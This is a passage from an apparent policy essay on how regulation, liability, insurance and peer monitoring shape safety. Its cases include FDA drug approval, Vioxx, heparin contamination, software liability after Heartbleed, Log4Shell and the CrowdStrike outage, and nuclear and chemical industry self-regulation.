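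The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, allowed the FDA to change or stop their trials, and ended automatic approval when the agency did not respond. Kapczynski notes in *Dangerous Times* (2018) that supporters of the amendments did not want to keep relying on the heroism of individual reviewers.

Some critics think the 1962 law was a greater disaster than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects and has led to deaths by reducing the number of useful new drugs. The FDA had indeed kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came from a different concern, that companies were charging high prices for drugs that barely worked. But the new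 control over trials did address how 20,000 Americans had come to take thalidomide.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals. It must send the results to the FDA before it tests the drug on people, usually in three phases. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | Main questions | Share of drugs that move on |
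|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work? What are the side effects? | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it work? Are there rarer or slower side effects? | 25–30% |

Together these rates imply that 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. Pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* cites an industry count that put the share at 6.7%, down from 10.4% in 2014. The whole clinical process took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Recruiting patients is slow, and months can pass between trials.

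Drugs have failed at similar rates for decades. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies going back to the 1960s and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials failed. About 77% of the failures were for biological reasons, such as toxicity or a lack of effect. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they blame the failures on animal tests that predict human results poorly. Whatever the reason, patients are better off without many of the drugs that companies send into trials.

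If the trials succeed, the FDA reviews the data and decides whether to approve the drug for a specific use. It also approves the label, which tells doctors about doses and risks. Surveillance continues after approval because trials are too small to find every danger. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

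### Why a rival cannot skip the trials

Without regulation, companies would probably test too little, to save money and to reach the market first. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) describes this as the standard justification for drug regulation. Requiring approval before sale largely removes the incentive to test too little, because a company that skips its trials cannot sell the drug.

In the two-company race in the first section, carelessness had the higher payoff whatever the rival did. Requiring approval before sale reduces a careless firm's payoff to zero or less, so a careful firm no longer has to worry that a careless one will reach patients first. This fits Askell and colleagues' explanation of why there is no race to the bottom in medicines. Companies can still compete, however, by designing trials that make their drugs look better than they are.

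Approval also produces information that the market would undersupply. Kapczynski argues that this is its main purpose, since trial results are public goods. A company with a patent on a drug can profit from good news about it, but has a strong incentive to avoid or hide bad news. Its rivals have some reason to look for the bad news, but each can free-ride on the others' research.

Suppose a dangerous drug earns $900 million, and a trial costing $400 million would reveal the danger. If its patients then switched equally to three competing drugs, each rival would gain $300 million. Together, the rivals would gain far more than the trial costs, but none would pay for it alone. Approval requires the drug's maker to pay for trials and show the results to a regulator that doesn't profit from sales.

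Katz adds that approval also benefits honest companies. If doctors can't tell good drugs from useless ones, they won't pay enough for the good ones, and companies will stop developing them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Liability alone did little to prevent it in Victorian Britain. In the 1890s the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it. After losing a lawsuit to a customer who did, they doubled the reward and extended it to 18 more ailments.

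Private organisations could in principle certify drugs instead, as the law professor Richard Epstein has proposed. Kapczynski replies that checking a drug is very different from rating a hotel. A typical application contains hundreds of thousands of pages of data, and reviewers may rerun the company's analyses or examine individual patients' records. A private certifier would need the same access and expertise, and a way to make companies cooperate.

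### Fewer new drugs after 1962

In the 12 years up to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single compound not previously sold) a year. Over the next eight years, the average was 16.1. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used earlier trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict that the average would have been about 41 without the 1962 law. He therefore attributed the entire fall to the law.

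Expert ratings suggested that few drugs had been ineffective even before 1962, so most of the missing drugs would probably have been useful. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net cost was like a 5% to 10% tax on medicines. This calculation left out the law's effects on safety, so any deaths or injuries the law prevented would reduce the net cost.

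Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman treated everything that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious even without a new law. To separate these causes, the economists compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing drugs for safety in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

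Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the new American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. More detailed estimates of the increase range from 1.8 to 2.3 times. These estimates could be too low, because British companies also sold to Americans and had to meet the same rules. The comparison also relies on only two years of British data from before the rules changed.

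The evidence that the 1962 law reduced innovation is therefore good, but Peltzman probably overstated the effect. Katz's argument that certification makes new drugs more valuable is also reasonable, and Peltzman raised the same possibility in a footnote. If that benefit had exceeded the cost of complying, though, the number of new drugs should have risen.

The drought in new drugs eventually ended. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* counts about 50 FDA approvals a year between 2018 and 2024, and 46 in 2025. Companies might have developed even more drugs under looser rules, so these figures don't refute Peltzman. Delay can also do great harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the unusually fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

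The FDA is now asking for less evidence. It traditionally required two well-controlled trials for most drugs, though a 1997 law let it accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one trial would normally be enough (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). The FDA issued detailed draft guidance in June (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

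If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. One larger trial with a stricter threshold can give the same protection against luck, as Makary has argued, but it can't reveal a mistake in its own design. Prasad and Makary expect the change to bring a surge in drug development. The consumer group Public Citizen points out that they cited no evidence for this.

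### What approval missed in Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Kapczynski reports that Merck's scientists had raised concerns early on about the drug's effect on the heart, but that none of the studies for FDA approval was designed to measure that risk. Merck also presented its data in published studies in ways that obscured the risk. It withdrew the drug after a longer trial, which was testing whether Vioxx prevented colon growths, found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it.

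Nearly 30,000 people brought claims over Vioxx, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them. Merck had to run trials to get approval, but it still had a lot of influence over what the trials could find. The threat of lawsuits might have pushed Merck to look harder for heart risks, but heart attacks are common among people who have never taken Vioxx, so victims would struggle to trace theirs to the drug. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and label changes after approval. Until then, the agency had mostly had to negotiate for them.

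Drug companies have argued that FDA approval of a label should protect them from lawsuits over its warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument for brand-name drugs. Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. The court held that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and found no clear evidence that the FDA would have objected.

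### Who updates the warning on a generic drug

Generic drugs are copies that other companies sell after the original maker's patents or other exclusive rights end. A 1984 law lets their makers rely on the original trials if they show that the copy has the same active ingredient and acts the same way in the body. Companies can therefore use a competitor's safety work, but only after a delay. Katz notes that the same law can extend the original maker's patent by up to five years, partly to make up for time lost to testing and review.

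The arrangement works less well for new information. A generic drug must carry the same warnings as the original, so its maker cannot strengthen them on its own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that, because of this rule, patients cannot sue generic makers under state law for failing to add a warning. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it blocked a claim that a generic painkiller's design was unreasonably dangerous, because the company could change neither the drug nor its label. Karen Bartlett, who had suffered severe burn-like skin injuries, lost a $21 million award.

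About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generic drugs. Suppose the original maker keeps 10% of a drug's sales and is liable only to its own customers. It bears about a tenth of the damages that a missing warning could cause, and the generic makers bear none. In the formula from Catalini and colleagues, ϑ is 0.1 for the original maker and zero for the generic makers. The original maker has little reason to keep studying the drug, and it may stop selling it.

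Other safeguards fill part of this gap. Generic makers must report side effects to the FDA and copy any new warning from the brand-name label, and the FDA can order a label change. Courts in California and Massachusetts have let patients who took a generic sue the original maker in some circumstances. This liability gives the original maker a stronger reason to update the label, but it also makes that company pay for harm from its competitors' sales. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

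### A fund for vaccine injuries

Fear of lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. After lawsuits surged in the 1980s, makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough raised their prices sharply or left the market. By the end of 1984 only one company still distributed it in the United States, and health officials told doctors to postpone some booster doses. A maker's departure is especially harmful because vaccines also protect people who have not had them. The maker can't charge those people, so it may leave even when its vaccine does far more good than harm.

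In 1986 Congress created a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, which began taking claims in 1988. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Families don't have to prove that anybody was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. They must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over a vaccine's design even if they reject the fund's decision.

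The fund helped keep manufacturers in the market, but it weakened their financial reason to make vaccines safer. A manufacturer pays the same tax on a safe vaccine as on a riskier one that prevents the same diseases. Vaccine safety therefore depends more on the FDA, on monitoring after sale and on doctors' willingness to recommend a product. A similar fund would be riskier in an industry without a strong regulator.

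### The heparin contamination

Heparin prevents blood clots during surgery and kidney dialysis. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines, and much of the raw material comes from small workshops in China. In early 2008, American hospitals reported that patients were having severe allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure after receiving heparin from Baxter. Baxter bought the active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, whose plant in Changzhou bought its material through middlemen.

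Somebody in this chain had replaced part of the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance that chemists can make from animal cartilage. An outbreak of pig disease had raised the price of real heparin, which made cheating more profitable.

The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting, and the substitute slowed clotting too. Scientists identified it only by examining its molecular structure with more advanced methods. A supplier that knows the buyer's test can look for a substitute that passes.

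Neither the FDA nor China's drug regulator had inspected the Changzhou plant. The FDA had confused it with another plant with a similar name. By April 2008 the FDA had reports of 81 deaths among patients who had such reactions after taking heparin. The reports could not establish that the contamination caused every death, and some of the patients were already very ill.

The organisation that sets official American standards for medicines soon added tests that could detect the substitute. The FDA opened offices in China later that year. A 2012 law explicitly made control over suppliers part of good manufacturing practice and required the FDA to inspect plants according to risk, at home and abroad. It also allowed the agency to block imports of drugs from factories that refused an inspection. These rules resemble those for aircraft makers, but powdered drug ingredients are harder to trace than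 aircraft parts with serial numbers.

Nobody has publicly established who added the substitute, so no court could make that person or company pay. Victims could still sue firms closer to them in the supply chain. In 2011 an Illinois jury ordered Baxter and Scientific Protein Laboratories to pay $625,000 over one patient's death. Such awards give even a seller that did nothing dishonest a reason to watch its suppliers.

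### What approval relies on

Approval works well for medicines partly because a company must name the use it wants to sell a drug for. Trials can then test the drug for one disease in one group of patients, rather than for everything doctors might do with it, which would be impossible. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses, but the evidence for those is often weaker.

The trials also need patients who can be compared and an outcome that researchers can measure, such as survival or blood pressure. The Vioxx trials were designed to measure other outcomes, not the most important one, the drug's effect on the risk of heart attack.

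A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a trial that ended ten years ago is still evidence about today's tablet and can also be evidence about a competitor's copy. Heparin is a partial exception because it is a mixture from animals, and its buyers found it hard to confirm that they were getting the same product each time.

Finally, most of the harm from a medicine falls on the people who take it, so volunteers in a trial face much the same dangers as later patients. However, thalidomide did its worst damage to children whose mothers had taken it. Antibiotics can also harm people who never take them by helping resistant bacteria spread, which a trial that follows only its own patients would miss.

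## Disclaimed liability in the software industry

A drug company must get a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine, and patients may sue it afterwards. Most software companies can release a program without such approval, and their contracts usually leave the customer with most of the loss if it fails. The industry's record therefore gives some idea of how much safety results from pressure from customers and voluntary effort alone.

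### How software makers avoided liability

Contracts are software companies' main protection from liability. American sales law lets a seller limit the buyer's remedy to repair or replacement, and a clause excluding commercial losses is presumed fair, according to FindLaw. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the program.

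The **economic loss rule** usually prevents a customer who has lost only money from getting around the contract by suing for negligence. A patient injured by faulty software in a radiation machine can still sue, because the rule does not cover physical injury and the patient never agreed to the licence. The rule makes some sense between two large businesses, which can decide in advance who will bear a loss and adjust the price, but less sense for a small clinic that has to accept the standard terms.

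Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a good or a service. Manufacturers of products can face strict liability, but providers of services generally can't, so *Software Product Liability* (1990) treated this as a threshold question. According to The Texas Lawbook, American courts since 1989 have almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards they apply to doctors and architects.

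In *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, Beard, Ford and colleagues make an economic case for limiting liability. They argue that strict liability may suit some software, but not programs that customers must choose, operate and maintain themselves. A company that ignores updates for a year causes part of its own loss, like the owner of a badly maintained aircraft. This argument would not apply to Timberline, though, because Mortenson could not have fixed the bug.

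### Why insecure software sells

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought that bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. The comparison covers only a few countries, but it suggests that liability affects how well companies spend money on security, not only how much.

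Anderson also thought that security products, like unregulated medicines, were a market for lemons, where buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't recognise. Anderson and Moore point out in *The Economics of Information Security* that even the seller often doesn't know how secure a program is, so the problem may be worse in software. Making sellers disclose what they know would solve only part of it.

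Speed matters more than security to a company trying to win a new market. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching to another later is expensive, so one company may end up with most of the market. Anderson thought it was often rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company building an operating system also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder.

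Users also have weak incentives to protect others. Anderson guessed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon.

Independent certification could in principle help buyers, but under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme, software companies choose and pay their own evaluators, so they can look for whoever will ask the fewest questions. Anderson found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the about half a dozen disputed cases he had been involved in.

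These incentives can change once a company dominates its market. In 2002, after several damaging computer worms, Microsoft stopped new work on Windows for about two months to look for security flaws, though no court had ordered it to. Large customers were complaining, and by then Microsoft had less to fear from a rival reaching the market first.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Most companies build their programs partly from open-source components, which anyone can use, inspect and modify for free. Such a component is a public good, and companies can free-ride on each other's efforts to keep it secure, as in Varian's model. Suppose 10,000 companies each expect to lose $1,000 a year from flaws in a component, and an engineer with a salary of $200,000 a year could halve the risk. The engineer would save the companies $5 million a year in total but only $500 each, so none would pay the salary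 alone.

OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, had roughly this problem. As of 2014, its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, and the project had one full-time developer. That April, researchers announced a flaw called Heartbleed. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, claim the message was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the length, so it returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about 17% of the web's secure servers were vulnerable.

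Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to important open-source projects. The money funded two full-time developers for OpenSSL. The sum was tiny for such companies, so cost had probably not stopped them from contributing earlier. No single company had been responsible for paying, and many had probably never asked who maintained the code.

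The same thing happened with Log4j, a component that records events in Java programs. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw called Log4Shell. If a program recorded a specially written line of text, Log4j could fetch code from an attacker's computer and run it. Typing the line into a chat window was sometimes enough. Log4j was maintained by volunteers, and Ralph Goers, one of the main ones, worked on it outside his full-time job.

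Many companies did not know they used Log4j, because it was hidden inside other components. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one American government department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw. The Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. Three years later, about 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

The response was larger this time. In 2022 an industry group proposed spending $150 million over two years on open-source security, and companies pledged an initial $30 million. A German government fund later gave about €600,000 to Log4j itself. But money tends to go to components that have already caused a disaster. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers were unpaid.

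In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years helping the tool's overworked maintainer and had gained control over new releases. The shortage of maintainers gave the attacker this opportunity.

### One update and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, unlike these projects, is a rich company whose customers pay for security. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file listing attacks for its Falcon program to detect. The file referred to 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but employees had to repair many machines by hand.

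The file reached customers everywhere at once because CrowdStrike did not try this type of update on a small group first. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, including many in hospitals, banks and airports. Fortune (2024) cites the insurer Parametrix's estimate that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Two other firms estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1.5 billion. Healthcare lost the most of any sector, at $1.94 billion, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that airlines had the highest cost per company.

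CrowdStrike's contracts left most of this loss with its customers. Its standard terms limited a customer's claim to the fees it had paid, according to Business Insider, although large customers may negotiate better terms. CrowdStrike's (2021) terms for one version of Falcon did not guarantee that the software would be free of errors, and they excluded its use in aircraft navigation and life support.

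CrowdStrike still incurred expenses from the outage, which its *Commitments and Contingencies* lists as $60 million and $118 million, after insurance, in the two financial years to January 2026. The next quarter added $18 million. The total of $196 million is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. That would put ϑ, the share of society's loss that a firm bears in the formula from Catalini and colleagues, below 0.04. This figure is rough because the expenses leave out CrowdStrike's lost sales and customer discounts, and Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies and travellers.

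Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and says it lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be under $10 million and asked why other airlines recovered faster (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue much of its lawsuit, including a claim of gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so this claim may be Delta's best chance of escaping the cap.

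Delta also alleged computer trespass, because it had opted out of automatic updates. The judge let this claim continue too, but rejected Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* suggests that the contract will probably limit any damages to single-digit millions. CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence. No court has decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

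Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its liability cap did not bind them. A federal court still dismissed their lawsuit in 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

Some customers may have recovered more than the contracts suggest. In a dispute with United Airlines, an insurer argued that third parties had already compensated United in full for its losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer would save money if a court agreed, so its claim is weak evidence.

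CrowdStrike also lost little business after the outage. Delta was still using Falcon when the judge ruled on its lawsuit, and CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months after the outage. The company did start releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them, so reputation probably had some effect, but only after the failure.

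### Finding and fixing flaws without liability

The software industry has become good at repairing products after sale. In **coordinated disclosure**, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and agrees to wait before publishing it. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a repair, called a patch, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Many companies also run **bug bounties**, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

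Looking for flaws does not obviously make software safer. In an example adapted from Anderson, a program has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of finding the one the attacker found. (Anderson's figures of 100,000 and 10% are ten times too high for these assumptions.) Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that removing one flaw from such a program hardly helps, and that publishing it could tell attackers where to look.

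The evidence mostly favours disclosing flaws publicly. Anderson and Moore cite work on FreeBSD, an operating system, which found that different people often rediscover the same flaws. People also found new flaws in its unchanged core less often over six years, so the supply of flaws was finite. Anderson and Moore also cite a study by Ashish Arora and colleagues, in which public disclosure made companies release fixes sooner. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws declined over time. Arora's group later estimated that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

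Deadlines also seem to push companies to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Companies fixed 93% of the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021, and their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Project Zero is unusually famous, though, and companies may respond more slowly to an unknown researcher.

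Bug bounties can be cheap. A 2013 study by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found that the bounty programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers had each cost less than $600,000 over three years, about as much as employing one security engineer. Each program had found roughly a quarter of the flaws that its browser's developers fixed. Bounties also attract useless reports. The open-source project curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of bad submissions, many written with AI.

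A patch protects only those who install it. After Heartbleed, the 100 most popular websites were all safe within 48 hours, but Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet and found many smaller sites still exposed weeks later. About 40% of the operators they warned patched the flaw, compared with 27% of a comparison group they did not warn, so some operators had apparently just not noticed it. Only about a tenth of vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates within a month, even though attackers might have copied the keys.

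Automatic updates avoid this delay, which matters more as attackers get faster. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 5 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, compared with 63 in 2018–19. But automatic updates can also spread faults quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Sending an update to a few customers first reduces this danger but leaves the rest exposed for a little longer.

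*Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) accepts that disclosure and bounties are effective but argues that they leave the underlying problem in place, which is that companies have too little reason to prevent flaws. That seems right for Log4Shell, where a good patch arrived quickly but users took years to install it.

### New duties in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, makes security a condition of selling most products that contain software. It covers phones, routers and programs, but leaves cars, aircraft and medical devices to other laws, along with many services that run entirely online. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send regulators an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027:

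| Who | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| A company that sells the product | Release it without known exploitable flaws; provide security updates, normally for at least five years; check the components it uses, including open-source ones |
| An open-source steward, such as a foundation that supports a project for commercial use | Have a security policy; cooperate with regulators; report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop |
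| A volunteer who contributes code | None |

Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but stewards cannot be fined. Early drafts alarmed open-source developers, who feared being held responsible for any company that used their work. The final version makes the company that earns money from the product responsible, much as aviation rules make the manufacturer responsible.

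A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also report it to the maintainers and share any fix it writes. That should reduce one kind of free-riding, in which a company repairs its own copy and leaves everyone else exposed. But the Act does not make anyone pay maintainers. A company can still wait for a competitor to fund the work, because a secure component satisfies the rules no matter who paid for it.

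Manufacturers will be able to assess most products themselves, without an outside inspection, so the Act relies heavily on regulators finding problems later. It also does not provide compensation for victims, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers.

### The American debate over software liability

Software liability has been called the "third rail of cybersecurity policy" in the United States (Pell and Dempsey, 2024, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*). The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy nonetheless proposed a law that would stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract, but shield from liability those that followed secure practices. Jim Dempsey of Stanford suggested basing liability on flaws in the product, and eligibility for the shield on how the company had developed it. Congress has not passed such a law.

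Supporters have focused on defining how careful a company must be, partly because they worry that judges and juries would be unpredictable. Musser (2025) asks what should happen after a court finds a company liable. In the CrowdStrike case, for example, a clear standard of care would help Delta prove its claim but might not bring it much money unless the law also changed the economic loss rule or the contractual cap.

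The government also tried using its power as a customer. Under Biden, software companies had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices before federal agencies could use their products. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew this requirement as too burdensome and let each agency decide what to ask for.

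## Mutual monitoring, shared insurance and voluntary accords

A serious accident at one American nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against every operator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators began inspecting one another's plants. Chemical manufacturers also promised to improve safety after the Bhopal disaster, but they left each company to check itself. AI companies are now trying arrangements that share some features with both.

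### Peer inspections after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but nobody made sure other plants learned from the incident.

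By the end of that year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company running a commercial reactor in the United States has joined. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and rate the plant. The ratings are shown to the other companies' chief executives but not to the public.

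A poor rating also costs money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to members' plants, uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. NEIL is a **mutual**, meaning its customers own it, and it sells only to INPO members.

Joseph Rees called nuclear operators "hostages of each other" in his book of that title about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A well-run company could lose its business because of a badly run one, as happened to many operators in Japan after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when nearly all the country's reactors shut down for years. The operators' shared reputation was a public good, so each could free-ride on the others' care unless somebody checked.

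Firms that police one another to protect a shared reputation have a reason to prevent accidents, but also to hide evidence of carelessness from outsiders. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out in court, and the companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners.

Peer pressure alone was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated warnings had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO shared damaging information with the NRC, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators that ignore INPO also face the NRC, which can revoke their licences, and Trout cites an argument by Rees and Neil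 Gunningham that a constant threat of tougher regulation is crucial to keeping the system going.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and there was no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison. The inspections could also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

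### One accident, a bill for every operator

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives operators a more direct stake in one another's safety. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to about $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

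These contributions are split among too many operators for any one of them to gain from inspecting another on its own. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and reduces the chance of an accident that would use up both layers by 1 in 100,000. The owner of one reactor saves an average of $1,660 in contributions, so it wouldn't pay for the inspection alone. But the owners of all 95 reactors together save about $158,000. They need an organisation like INPO to collect the money and send the inspectors.

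Congress introduced the shared insurance layer in 1975, but the operators did not create INPO until after Three Mile Island. Trout sees this as a reason to doubt that the prospect of a shared bill after a disaster is enough to make companies cooperate beforehand. But the original charge was only $5 million per reactor, which may have been too small to motivate them.

A careless operator also contributes the same amount to the shared layer as every other operator. Its main financial reasons to be careful are instead the risk of wrecking a plant worth billions and the premiums it pays each year.

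### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with the Responsible Care programme, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988 and made a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They assessed their own progress, and a member that did badly faced no fine or increase in its insurance premium.

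Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,600 American factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They took each factory's toxic releases from government records and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared the factory's total with the amount expected from a factory of its size in the same industry, so that a company would not look cleaner just because it had shrunk.

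They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster. On the measure that adjusted for size and industry, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with well-known names were more likely to join, as were those that polluted more than expected for their size and industry. This looks like adverse selection. If outsiders can't tell which members keep their promises, membership is most attractive to a company with a bad record, which can improve its reputation without changing much.

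Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways King and Lenox's data did not capture. Non-members may also have learned from the codes, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. But the programme looked worse when Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods to account for companies' choice to join, in data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

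In the mid-2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. A certificate means that a company has procedures for finding and fixing problems, but doesn't guarantee that it pollutes less. In another study, covering 1988 to 2010, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Most of that period came before certification began, so the estimate doesn't show how much the audits added.

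The two sets of findings are compatible. An explosion damages the company's own factory and may injure its staff, while pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Members may therefore have used the programme to reduce the accidents that harmed them most and ignored the codes that mainly protected others.

### Why the nuclear programme had more force

INPO's inspectors visited plants themselves, and a bad rating had consequences. Responsible Care originally had neither inspections nor consequences for bad performance. The number of companies mattered too. A few dozen companies ran all the American reactors, which were similar enough for an engineer from one plant to judge another. The chemical association had well over a hundred members making thousands of different products, and many smaller manufacturers never joined.

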